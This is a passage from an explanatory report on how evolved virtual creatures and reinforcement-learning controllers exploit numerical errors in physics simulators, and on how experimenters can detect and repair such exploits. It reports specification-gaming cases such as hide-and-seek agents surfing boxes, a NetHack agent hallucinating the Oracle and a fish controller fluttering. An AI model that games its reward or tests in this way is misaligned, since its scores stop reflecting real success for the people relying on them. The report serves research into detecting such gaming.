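Recent studies still use this simulator. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) limits robots to a grid of five by five cells, as is standard practice, and *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) also evolves robots in the simulator.

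Some contact errors remain with a fixed step. Evolution Gym computes its penalty forces before each step and holds them constant until the next, which can add energy to a bounce. The step must also be short enough for the stiffest body and the fastest motion the experiment allows. Itasca's manual warns that with a fixed step, pieces can pass through one another or overlap so deeply that the resulting forces blow a nearly motionless assembly apart.

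Experimenters can also limit fast motion by restricting how the robot's muscles are driven. Evolution Gym changes the natural lengths of the muscle springs gradually, which favours long, smooth movements over abrupt ones. In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), which uses the same simulator, the controller also chooses a new action only at every fifth time step, to limit rapid motions that might make the simulation unstable.

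## How a numerical exploit is told from a real gait

People found most known exploits by noticing an implausible speed or watching the creature move. Taylor and Massey also counted engine warnings, but a small, steady gain in energy may not trigger any. The score can also look normal. *EC surprising us again*, a March 2026 University of Tsukuba post on evolutionary computation, describes a student who was evolving soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The best score started low, rose over the generations and levelled off, as it does in a successful run. The student's supervisor knew that the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation.

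A video is enough to show that a robot is exploiting an error if the robot flies. It is less useful if the robot walks 20 per cent faster than its muscles allow, and viewers may mistake a physically valid gait for an exploit because it looks absurd. Measurements can help in both cases, though each misses some kinds of error.

### Energy over a whole gait cycle

In a steady gait on level ground or in still water, a creature ends each cycle with the same speed, height and spring tension as it had at the start. The changes in *K*, *G* and *S* are then all zero. If nothing outside does work on the creature, the spurious energy per cycle is

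*R* = *Q* − *M*

which is the energy lost to friction, drag and impacts minus the work of the muscles. If a creature loses 5 joules per cycle and its muscles supply 3, the engine must supply the other 2.

The audit has to cover whole cycles because semi-implicit Euler makes the energy rise and fall within each swing without any lasting gain.

The muscle work in each step equals the muscle force times the distance the part actually moved. Under explicit Euler, someone who instead calculated that distance from the average of the old and new velocities would count the surplus (*hF*)²/2*m* as muscle work and miss the error.

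Energy losses are harder to measure, because a solver may combine friction, impact and position correction in a single impulse. Measuring only some of the losses can still prove that the engine is adding energy, because the unmeasured losses can only increase the total. For example, if a swimmer's trunk has a drag coefficient of 5 kilograms per second and cruises at 1 metre per second, the trunk alone loses 5 watts to the water. If the muscles deliver an average of 3 watts, the engine must be adding at least 2 watts, however much the flaps lose. If the muscles deliver 6 watts, the trunk's loss alone can't show whether the engine is adding energy.

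Even a complete energy audit gives only a net figure. If the integrator removes 2 joules per cycle and faulty contacts add 2, *R* is zero, although the creature may still depend on the energy from those contacts for its speed.

### Momentum in empty space

To look for a momentum leak, an experimenter can place the creature in empty space, without ground, fluid or gravity, start it at rest, and let its muscles work. The total momentum should stay at zero and the centre of mass should stay where it is, however the parts move. Erez and colleagues ran this kind of test on their floating humanoid, called the "astronaut". Unlike in their energy test, they left its muscles, joint limits and self-contact on.

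This test would settle whether the paddle creatures Hayles describes could really propel themselves by hitting their own bodies. The experimenter should record the creature's centre of mass as well as its momentum, because a faulty position correction can move the creature without giving it any velocity.

Some drift in momentum and energy is normal, so the test needs a tolerance. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write physics simulations, includes automatic checks of both with a tolerance of 5 per cent. If the total momentum should be zero, the drift can't be expressed as a percentage of it, but the experimenter can compare the drift with the sum of the sizes of the parts' momenta. A fixed tolerance can also miss small gains that accumulate. An energy gain of 1.6 per cent per bounce would pass a 5 per cent check on one bounce but compounds to 17 per cent over ten.

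A test for exploits needs the same engine settings that were used during evolution. In *SimBenchmark*, Legged Robotics compared its own engine, RaiSim, with four others. The benchmark includes energy and momentum tests on a simulated four-legged robot, and ODE came first for momentum. But Legged Robotics switched off position correction for most of the benchmark, because it adds artificial forces that do not preserve energy or momentum. A good result with the correction off does not show that a creature evolved with it on has a real gait.

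The empty-space test will not detect an exploit that adds energy but conserves momentum, as the exploits of the twitching swimmers and vibrating soft robots probably did. A creature may also move differently in empty space if its controller relies on signals from the ground.

### Half the time step

An experimenter can check a gait by repeating the trial with half the time step and comparing the creature's speed. Integration errors shrink with the time step, so speed gained from them should fall, while the speed of a real gait settles to a fixed value as the step shrinks.

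The bouncing mass with no muscles gains a fraction of its energy at each bounce, equal to about (π/2)*h*ω, where h is the time step. With ω = 100 radians per second, halving the time step from 1 millisecond to 0.5 cuts the gain from about 16 per cent to about 8. The table compares a mass dropped from 10 centimetres with an invented gait whose true speed is 0.5 metres per second. The heights include the small extra growth during each contact.

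| Time step (ms) | Energy gained per bounce | Height after ten bounces (cm) | Speed of the real gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent | 48 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 8 per cent | 22 | 0.510 |
| 0.25 | 4 per cent | 15 | 0.505 |
| 0.125 | 2 per cent | 12 | 0.503 |

If the error is proportional to the step, doubling the half-step result and subtracting the full-step result gives an estimate of the error-free value. For the gain per bounce, this is 2 × 8 − 16 = 0, so the whole gain is spurious. For the gait, it is 2 × 0.51 − 0.52 = 0.50 metres per second. The same calculation can separate real from spurious speed when a creature has both. A creature that moves at 0.8 metres per second with the full step and 0.6 with the half step has an estimated real speed of 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4 metres per second, so half of its original speed came from the error.

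Halving the time step once can mislead if both steps are much too long. Erez and colleagues simulated a robot hand holding an object and looked for the longest step at which the object stayed in the hand. It was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Someone who tested Bullet at 1 millisecond and then at 1/2 would have seen the hand lose the object both times, and might have wrongly concluded that the grasp was physically impossible.

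Some errors do not shrink with the time step. Baumgarte correction adds more energy at shorter steps if the gap it corrects stays the same size. A collision routine that pushes a part out through the wrong face of a block will do so at any step length. A result that holds after the step is halved several times is therefore free of most integration error, but the rules the engine is integrating may still be wrong.

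A real gait can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to energy. If the controller updates once per physics step, halving the step doubles how often it acts and may upset its rhythm. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the interval between controller updates fixed in simulated time.

Chaotic motion is a bigger problem because small differences grow, so two runs of a tumbling creature may separate after a few seconds even if both are accurate. Erez and colleagues dealt with this by making a reference run with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond. They then started short runs with longer steps from points along the reference, measured how far each one strayed, and averaged the results of ten such runs for each step length. This measures the accuracy of the motion without requiring two long runs to end in the same place.

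### Another integrator or another engine

Changing only the integrator shows whether a gait depends on one method's errors. A twitching swimmer that evolved under explicit Euler should slow down sharply under Runge–Kutta with the same time step, while a slow paddler's speed should hardly change. The test works best in open water, because Runge–Kutta loses its accuracy advantage once bodies collide.

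Switching to a different physics engine also changes how contacts and joints are simulated. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami describe a version of Sims's system with interchangeable physics engines (ODE, Newton Game Dynamics and DynaMechs). They made the engines interchangeable to take advantage of upgrades and to run the program on different operating systems. This design would also let an experimenter compare an evolved creature's behavior across engines, but they describe no such comparison, and the throwing creatures they report all evolved in ODE.

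Failure in a second engine does not prove that a creature was exploiting the first. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, considered but rejected testing engines against one another. Engines may use different formulas for elastic materials, and their integrators treat energy differently, so two correct programs can give different results. A walker that relies on a certain amount of grip may fall over in an engine with another friction model, even if it never gained spurious energy.

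Agreement between engines does not prove that they are accurate either. In the pendulum test by Wang and colleagues, Isaac Sim and Newton gave nearly the same swing period, but their results were 10 and 9 per cent longer than the real period.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that an experiment in Isaac Lab, a robot-training program, can now run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo, and the two make different contact errors. Two studies can therefore use the same simulator but different physics, so a report of this test has to include the underlying engine and its settings.

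### A shifted start

Moving a simulated creature a metre to the left on a flat, uniform floor can change how far it walks, although it should not. The computer stores each coordinate with a limited number of digits, so the same step rounds differently in different places. In single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, neighbouring values are about a ten-millionth of a metre apart near 1 metre from the origin and 0.06 millimetres apart near 1,000 metres.

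In *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation*, Pilat, Suzuki and Arita (2012) demonstrated the effect by simulating a simple virtual creature for a set number of time steps from different starting positions and scoring it by distance. The starting position changed the score, and in long trials the differences became large.

The length of the trial matters because a sensitive motion can amplify a rounding error exponentially. If a difference of a ten-millionth of a metre doubles every half second, it grows to about a tenth of a millimetre after five seconds and about 10 centimetres after ten.

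Unlike the errors of explicit Euler, rounding errors can push a creature either way, so they mainly scatter the scores. This scatter can still affect which creature wins. Suppose 300 equally good creatures average 2 metres, and rounding gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The top scorer will typically reach almost 2.9 metres, although it is no better than the others.

Rerunning the winner from twenty slightly different positions can show whether its score was luck. The positions must differ because a deterministic program repeats the same rounding errors when it starts from exactly the same position. A lucky creature's average should fall back to about 2 metres, but a creature that gains energy from the engine in every stride should keep scoring about 2.9 metres, and so should one with a genuinely better gait. Halving the time step or auditing the energy can then distinguish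 between the last two.

An exploit that depends on exact timing, such as hitting a joint-limit spring at the right moment, may also fail when the start is shifted, which makes its earlier success look like luck. If sensors let the controller correct its timing, the creature may keep gaining energy. Results for real gaits can vary widely too when the engine responds erratically at contacts. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE on this point and argues that small changes at the start should ideally cause predictable changes in the result.

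### What the tests would find in the known cases

The table lists the results expected if the explanations in the earlier sections are right. The accounts of these creatures include none of the three tests.

| Creature | Energy balance | Momentum in empty space | Shorter time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmer | More energy lost than the muscles supply | Conserved | Speed falls |
| Self-striking jumper | Sudden gain when the corners meet | Conserved, if the error affects only energy | Uncertain, because a coding error may remain |
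| Paddle creature, if its engine leaked momentum | Depends on the error | Changes at each blow | Uncertain |
| Vibrating soft robot | Gain at each floor contact | Conserved | Vibration weakens |
| Tower that falls over | Balances | Conserved | Distance hardly changes |

For the soft robots, the experimenter would have to override the rule that sets the time step from the number of cells. The falling tower passes all three tests, so only a person who knows the purpose of the experiment can reject it.

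### Limbs that swing clear of the ground

Some gaits that look like exploits may obey the laws of physics. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs, evolved in populations of 10,000. A few generated forward momentum by swinging limbs that never touched the ground.

Such a gait does not need a momentum leak, because the rest of the body can push against the ground while the limb swings. Suppose a 1-kilogram robot swings a 200-gram limb forwards at 2 metres per second while friction holds the rest of its body still. The ground has then supplied 0.4 newton-seconds of momentum. If the foot lifts as the limb reaches the end of its swing, the limb pulls the body along and the whole robot moves forwards at 0.4 metres per second. It can then swing the limb back in mid-air without losing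 that momentum.

In empty space, the same swing should not move the robot's centre of mass. If the robot still moved forwards, its gait would be an exploit.

The contact rules make a large energy gain from the ground unlikely. On flat ground, the simulator stopped any mass that touched down, which can remove kinetic energy but not add it. The rule also gave the feet unlimited grip, and Strgar and colleagues warn that on other surfaces it would let robots climb like geckos. For rugged ground, they made friction depend on a mass's speed along the surface or its speed into the surface, whichever was smaller, and at least two of the limb-swingers evolved there. Integration errors could still have added energy through the springs inside the body, which an energy audit or a shorter time step would reveal.

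The team also automatically filtered out unstable robots. Each robot went through 35 rounds of training, and the program discarded any whose score became infinite or undefined, or jumped sharply from one round to the next. The researchers had found that such jumps usually meant an unstable body, which could produce large artificial distances. The filter removed an average of 0.2 per cent of robots per run. It would miss a robot whose false gain grew smoothly as its controller improved.

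Building the robot is the most direct test of a gait. Strgar and colleagues built one evolved design, a simpler one with two motors. It moved 0.8 body lengths in five cycles, compared with 0.6 in simulation. When they replaced one motor with a passive spring, the robot no longer moved forwards. This is good evidence that the robot's gait was real, but they did not build the limb-swingers.

### Searching engines for errors automatically

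All of these tests start with a suspicious creature, whereas fuzzing looks for errors in the engine itself by running it on many altered inputs. Xiao and colleagues designed PHYFU to detect wrong results without having the right ones for comparison. It relies on the fact that, in a deterministic system without friction or chaos, two different starting states under the same outside forces cannot lead to the same final state.

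PHYFU takes a valid starting state, changes it slightly and simulates both versions. It then adjusts the change to bring the two final states together, using gradients the engine calculates to measure how the starting state affects the result. If the final states become nearly identical while the starting states remain clearly different, the engine has made an error. If the gradients fail to bring the final states together, PHYFU reports an error in the gradients. It also prioritises starting states far from those already found harmless, which increased the number of errors found by 13 to 195 per cent.

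Xiao and colleagues tested four engines, Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, in two settings each. Every engine simulated a group of bouncing balls and one other setting, such as a robot arm or a soft body that jumped. They ran 10,000 inputs per setting, and 5,932 of the 80,000 triggered errors, though the researchers considered 341 of those possible false alarms. One bug can affect many inputs, and the researchers and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs by publication. Many of the errors were in the gradients, which affect training but not the motion.

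A virtual creature could exploit one bug in the Nimble physics engine. When several objects collided at once, the engine applied the impulse between each pair twice. A doubled impulse makes the objects separate at (1 + 2*e*) times their approach speed, where *e* is the coefficient of restitution. With *e* = 0.5 the energy of their relative motion would quadruple, and with *e* = 1 it would increase ninefold. Xiao and colleagues report that the bug also doubled the system's total momentum. Collisions between two parts behaved correctly, but a creature that learned to bring three parts together at once could have gained energy each time.

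Brax applied contacts only at the end of a time step, even if the objects had met earlier. Similarly, the soft robots' cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected the contact. A Brax user had independently found the problem in Brax after getting poor training results.

PHYFU's assumptions exclude most walking creatures because they need friction and may move chaotically. PHYFU can show that an engine contains an error, but not whether a particular creature uses that error.

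Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) that this kind of fuzzing also struggles with failures that arise from interactions between an application, its engine and its users. They tried to automate the job of spotting physics failures in video by testing several AI systems on 1,000 clips they had collected from games, half of which showed such failures. The best system, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Today's models may do better, but a small energy gain can be invisible in a video.

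The newest tool, SimuGuard, audits individual trials of simulated robots that handle objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in October. The tool records every physics step and flags an object that suddenly speeds up after a contact by more than gravity or the robot could cause. In one trial, a robot had correctly placed a 10-gram can in a basket. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one step, a gain of 2.4 joules, while no part of the robot was touching it. PhysX had wrongly detected a deep overlap between the can and the basket wall.

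To find such causes, SimuGuard replays the trial exactly until 0.1 seconds before the suspicious event, then changes one engine setting. Any difference that follows must come from that setting. When Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects, 18 of 21 trials that had failed on the basket task succeeded. The timing matters because applying the same limit throughout trials of another task reduced a robot's success rate from 90 to 50 per cent. Changing the engine throughout a creature's trial could likewise disrupt a real gait.

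People still have to check SimuGuard's flags. Five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events on the basket task to be physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks only 26 and 30 per cent of the flags were real errors. SimuGuard also tracks the objects a robot handles rather than the robot's own body, so it would need changes before it could audit virtual creatures. It detects only large, sudden errors, in which an object moves at more than 1.5 times the speed that gravity can account for. The bouncing mass that gains 16 per cent in energy at each contact leaves only 8 per cent faster than it arrived, so SimuGuard would never flag it.

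## Why selection finds these errors, and how good the record is

A physics engine can contain an error for years without anyone noticing, because ordinary use rarely triggers it. An evolutionary run tries thousands of bodies and movements and keeps those that score best. The score depends on distance or height, not on where the energy came from, so two swimmers that cover the same distance score equally even if one got half its energy from errors in the integrator.

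### An easier target than walking

An energy leak, any repeatable way for a creature to gain spurious energy, can turn up before a walking gait because it may need fewer features. As an invented example, suppose a creature can walk only if it has a leg that reaches the ground, a muscle that drives the leg in rhythm and a second leg that moves at the right moment. If each feature appears independently in one random creature in 30, one creature in 27,000 can walk. At the same odds, a leak that needs only a small part and a fast muscle appears in one creature in 900.

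Robert Feldt encountered such a case in 1997, when he evolved software to brake a simulated aircraft as it landed on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues recount that he expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, and the landing earned a perfect score.

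Behaviours that many designs can produce have the same advantage even when they involve no error. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on real robots, which had to drive towards a lamp. Many of the evolved robots reached it by spinning. A very large range of connection strengths produced spinning, while steering straight at the lamp required finely balanced connections.

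When bodies evolve too, mutations can change masses, sizes and points of contact as well as movements. In Sims's system, mutations typically changed a number in proportion to its size, so ten mutations that each shortened a part by a fifth would leave it at about a tenth of its original length. One node could also describe several limbs, so a single mutation could shrink them all, and each copy came with its own controller. In Krčah's system, mutations could not delete a block, so a block that got in the way of one swimmer shrank to the minimum size. Nothing suggests that this block leaked energy, but it shows that tiny parts can arise without any reward for them.

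Letting evolution change a creature's body does not necessarily make energy-gaining errors more common. It adds designs that don't trigger an error along with designs that do, and an error that requires an exact combination of sizes may be rarer among random bodies than among random movements of one suitable body.

### The chance of finding a leak

Suppose one random creature in 10,000 triggers a leak. A population of 300 over 50 generations gives 15,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the chance that every creature missed the leak would be 0.9999^15,000, or about 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one found it would be about 78 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for rarer leaks and longer searches.

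| Random creatures that trigger the leak | One run (15,000 trials) | 20 runs (300,000 trials) | One million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 per cent | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 per cent | 95 per cent | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 per cent | 26 per cent | 63 per cent |

Real trials depend on one another, because every creature after the first 300 resembles its parents. Those first 300 are random, and on their own they have a 3 per cent chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 leak. If the early survivors are very unlike any creature that would find a leak, thousands of their descendants may be too. Sims noted that an interbreeding population often became uniform, while separate runs could end with completely different ways of moving. Twenty separate runs are therefore a better way to find rare errors than one run twenty times as long.

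Once a creature has a leak, selection multiplies it. Sims gave each survivor offspring in proportion to its score. Suppose one of 60 survivors has a leak and scores twice as much as each of the others, and half its offspring inherit the leak. It has about eight offspring on average, so the next generation contains about five leaking creatures, counting the parent. The following generations contain about 23 and then about 90, more than enough to fill all 60 survivor places.

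Taylor and Massey's program compared two creatures only by which scored higher. With their settings, the best creature became a parent of about four new creatures per generation, regardless of the size of its lead.

Selection helps most when a weak form of the error already improves the score. The twitching swimmers could probably improve gradually, because explicit Euler cancels part of the drag on a flap even when the flap's oscillation still dies away. Each slightly faster twitch could have brought slightly more speed. The self-striking jumpers, however, had to bring two corners together in a certain way, and a near miss may have gained them nothing.

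Selection can also lead a population away from a leak. Some of Taylor and Massey's early swimmers gave one push and then drifted to a halt. They outscored most of the random creatures and took over the population, and in many runs no easy mutation improved on them. A population stuck there could miss a leak for the same reason it missed steady swimming.

### Whether discovery is inevitable

Sims's 1994 warning that evolving creatures will "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors, is too strong if taken literally. Without help from selection, more than 98 runs in 100 would miss a leak that one creature in a million triggers. Errors that only remove energy would lower a creature's score, and rounding errors that push a creature in random directions give selection little to build on.

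Taylor and Massey agreed with Sims, but more cautiously. They wrote that evolutionary algorithms "will almost inevitably" encounter weaknesses in an engine's stability, which is a weaker claim than saying that creatures will profit from them. Their evidence was mainly the exploding creatures. Their agreement adds some support to his claim because they had also tried more than one engine, but they were rebuilding his system and used much the same search method.

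*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes the same claim about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error to earn more reward. According to the paper, such a program "will inevitably discover" and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies in a simulator. The paper cites work from 2018 in support.

Some errors still go unnoticed after a lot of searching. In the arcade game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that, after decades of play, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

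*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another example from the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to reach a character called the Oracle. One program learned to eat a yellow mold that caused hallucinations, which made monsters change their appearance at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms tested on the same game had not found this trick.

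Neither game tests a physics engine, but both show that whether an error is found depends on the search as well as the error. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) say more generally in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A narrower version of Sims's claim is easier to defend, namely that repeated runs will probably find an error if exploiting it raises the score and small mutations can increase the gain.

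No one knows how often this happens, because runs without an exploit give researchers no anecdote to report. Sims ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each, but he did not publish how many runs there were or how many ended in an exploit. Lehman and colleagues add that papers, by convention, report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. They suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, but a survey would miss any exploit that nobody noticed.

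Even a small count would help. If an experimenter checked the winners of 20 independent runs and found no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 runs without a leak, that upper limit would fall to 1 per cent. The filter that Strgar and colleagues used gives only the rate of unstable bodies, not the rate of winners that depended on an error.

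### Where the stories come from

The accounts of the twitching swimmers, the self-striking jumpers and the vibrating soft robots take up three paragraphs of the 2018 collection. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as "greatest hits". The version published in *Artificial Life* in 2020 has the same numbers.

Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, including Sims, Cheney and Krčah. The accounts are therefore first-hand and unlikely to be invented or badly garbled, and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked. But they give no energy measurements for any of the three cases, and selecting the best stories favours spectacular failures. A creature that gained 5 per cent in speed from a faulty joint might have gone unnoticed, or been left out because it made a poor anecdote.

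Sims's 1994 paper supports the story of the falling creatures much better than the other two stories about his work. It mentions that creatures can reach high speeds by simply falling over and explains how to prevent this. It contains only the general warning about physics errors and the remark that letting creatures find bugs is a "lazy and often amusing approach" to debugging, which suggests that Sims had already seen it happen. Neither the physics section nor the results mention twitching, creatures that hit themselves or an earlier Euler integrator. The omission is weak evidence against the stories, because Sims described the simulation only briefly and was presenting the creatures that worked.

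*Specification Gaming Examples*, the copy of Krakovna's list, makes the written record look older than it is. It lists each example's original source separately from the place where the compilers learned of it.

| Entry in the list | Original source it names | What that source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Sims, 1994 | The behaviour and a remedy |
| Twitching | Sims, 1994 | A general warning about physics errors |
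| Clapping (the self-striking jumpers) | Sims, 1994 | The same general warning |
| Floor collisions (the soft robots) | Cheney and colleagues, 2013 | No mention of the exploit |

All four entries credit Lehman and colleagues as the compilers' source, so the 1994 paper, the 2018 collection and the list provide only one independent account of the twitching swimmers. The entries for Sims give the title of his film, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, but link to the paper, which has a slightly different title. The word "clapping" comes from the list, and the entry that uses it leaves out the touching corners and the jump.

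Dharna and colleagues handle their sources more carefully. Their collection, whose authors include Krakovna, Lehman and Clune, is a sequel to the one from 2018. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, and an appendix gives the source of each anecdote. Like the earlier collection, it gathers surprises and does not count the experiments that produced none.

### A fault in the score or in the world

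Lehman and colleagues classify the twitching, self-striking and vibrating creatures under "unintended debugging", separately from the cases they attribute to misspecified fitness functions. Krakovna lists both groups as specification gaming, because both meet the stated goal but not the intended one.

Krakovna and colleagues defend the wider use of the term because they count the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of a task's specification. They argue, for example, that the task for Code Bullet's walker with the overlapping legs was misspecified because the designer had made false assumptions about the simulated physics. In their view, the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designer of a real traffic system might likewise assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

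Even within the 2018 collection, simulator errors are hard to separate from misspecified fitness functions. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled this out. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function, although the fault lay in the physics model. The energy calculated by the model was also the fitness score, so any error in the model was also an error in the score. They classify Feldt's aircraft example as debugging, although a wrongly calculated force fed directly into the score there too.

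Dharna and colleagues also separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, but they call the line between them "necessarily fuzzy" and sometimes classify a case by how it was fixed. In one of their cases, programs playing the video game StarCraft II moved their units out of the area the programs controlled, and the game's own capable software took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary of that area, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had penalised the programs for leaving instead, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

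Classifying a case by how it was fixed gives odd results. Sims stopped the falling creatures by letting them settle before the trial, without changing the score, so their behaviour would count as a flaw in the environment. If an experimenter subtracted points for rapid joint movement, the twitching swimmers' behaviour would count as a flaw in the reward, even though the integrator would be just as inaccurate as before. Asking whether the behaviour would persist in an accurate engine avoids this problem, because the answer does not depend on the fix.

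The choice matters when someone uses the list as evidence. Four of its seven entries on evolved creatures involve errors in simulated physics: twitching, clapping, floor collisions and the self-intersecting walker. Two others, falling and pole vaulting, would also work in an accurate engine, and the seventh comes from a survival game whose creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. All seven are evidence that designers overlook things, but the four physics errors are not evidence that a sensible-looking score can reward the wrong behaviour even when the physics is right.

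### Learned controllers with fixed bodies

Reinforcement learning, which usually trains a controller for a fixed body, has found similar errors. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, with movable boxes and ramps. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues describe how hiders removed ramps by pushing them into a corner until the ramps passed through the wall. Both tricks resemble the collision errors that evolved creatures exploited, although neither account gives forces or speeds.

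Seekers also stood on a box, held it and "surfed" to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. A real animal on a box would push the box backwards as hard as it pushed itself forwards. The simulation left out this backward push, so the agent and box gained momentum that nothing else lost. The fault was in how the designers had modelled the agents' movement, so a perfect integrator would not have removed it.

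The list's half-cheetah entry, from 2021, is about a two-dimensional running robot in MuJoCo. A program planned the robot's movements with a learned model and was rewarded for forward velocity. This led to an overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the computer to store. The entry includes no explanation of how the velocity became so high.

A robotic fish is a much better documented case. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft fish whose single motor bends its tail. Their simulated water had no wake, and the force it exerted on each part of the fish depended only on how fast that part was moving at that moment. Tail speed is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency, so a 10-degree stroke once a second gave the same thrust as a 1-degree stroke ten times a second. Real fish get much of their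 thrust from the swirling water that large strokes leave behind.

When the controller could command the motor freely, it settled on a small, fast flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the controller made the strokes smaller and more frequent. Maloney and colleagues had fitted the water forces to recordings of the real fish. In those recordings, 92 per cent of the tail's velocity power, a measure of how strongly it moves at each frequency, lay below 4 Hz, compared with 44 per cent under the free controller. Most of the free controller's motion therefore relied on forces that nobody had checked against real water.

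The flutter looks like the twitching of Sims's swimmers, but its cause is different. The error is in the formula for the water, so the simulated energy can balance and a shorter time step would not expose the error. Sims's water had no wake either, so even his corrected engine could have overestimated how well fast, small strokes work. Maloney and colleagues never tried the flutter on the real fish, which might have swum well with it.

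Other researchers have compared such behaviour with that of a real robot or with a more accurate physics simulation. *The Open Ant* (July 2026) describes a four-legged research robot. In early experiments, controllers earned high rewards by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, but the real robot could not reproduce the behaviour.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives counts for simulators that neural networks learned from recordings of a walking robot. In some of these simulators, controllers fell in at most one of 512 trials, but the same controllers fell in all 80 trials outside them. The networks had learned from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which included a fall.

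## Repairs to the simulator and what they cost

An experimenter who finds a numerical exploit can change the integrator, the constraint solver, the bodies and muscles that creatures may have, or the fitness function. Most repairs still allow some other exploit, and many slow the simulation or rule out motions that real physics allows.

### Shorter steps and other integrators

Shortening the time step is the simplest repair. In the earlier example of a mass bouncing on a penalty spring, the energy gain of about 16 per cent per bounce was roughly proportional to the step, so cutting the gain to 1 per cent requires about 16 times as many steps. If the physics uses nearly all the computing time, a run of four to eight hours, like those of Taylor and Massey, would take about three to five days.

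An engine can also divide each step into substeps, which lets the controller keep updating at its original rate. By default, Rapier takes steps of 1/60 second with four substeps, each about 4 milliseconds long. But if an engine checks for collisions only once per full step, a fast part can still get deep into another before the engine responds.

Changing the integrator can be much cheaper. Semi-implicit Euler needs no extra force calculations, and under it the same bounce gains or loses at most about 0.25 per cent. But no integrator is best for every motion. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's manual, describes five:

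| Integrator | What it treats implicitly | Known behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (default) | Joint damping | An ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges |
| implicitfast (recommended) | Most velocity-dependent forces | Handles the ellipsoid, but a complicated pendulum diverges |
| implicit | The same, plus rotational forces in jointed bodies | The pendulum loses energy instead |
| discrete (new in September 2026) | Damping, springs and contacts | Stable with very stiff springs, but takes energy from them |
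| RK4 | Nothing | Conserves the pendulum's energy well, but can be less stable with strong damping |

According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the default Euler integrator does not treat fluid viscosity implicitly. Drag on a swimmer's thin flap in thick fluid could therefore overcorrect and reverse the flap's motion at every step. The manual suggests using one of the implicit integrators, or joint damping if the aim is only to slow the motion.

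Neither repair corrects coding errors in the collision routine.

### Limits on position correction

Baumgarte stabilization closes a gap or overlap *d* at a speed of β*d*/*h*, and two overlapping parts can fly apart at that speed. Capping the speed limits the energy this adds. The table gives the kinetic energy added for an effective mass of 1 kilogram and a time step *h* of 0.01 seconds. The cap of 3 metres per second is Rapier's default, and the lower cap is for comparison.

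| Overlap | β | No cap | Cap of 3 m/s | Cap of 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.2 | 0.02 J | 0.02 J | 0.005 J |
| 5 cm | 0.2 | 0.5 J | 0.5 J | 0.005 J |
| 1 cm | 1 | 0.5 J | 0.5 J | 0.005 J |
| 5 cm | 1 | 12.5 J | 4.5 J | 0.005 J |

The higher cap changes only the last row. It makes an explosion less violent but would not stop a creature from gaining a little energy in every stride. The lower cap removes almost all the energy, but the engine then needs at least half a second to separate parts that overlap by 5 centimetres. A low cap can also spoil legitimate motion, as Zhou and colleagues found with PhysX.

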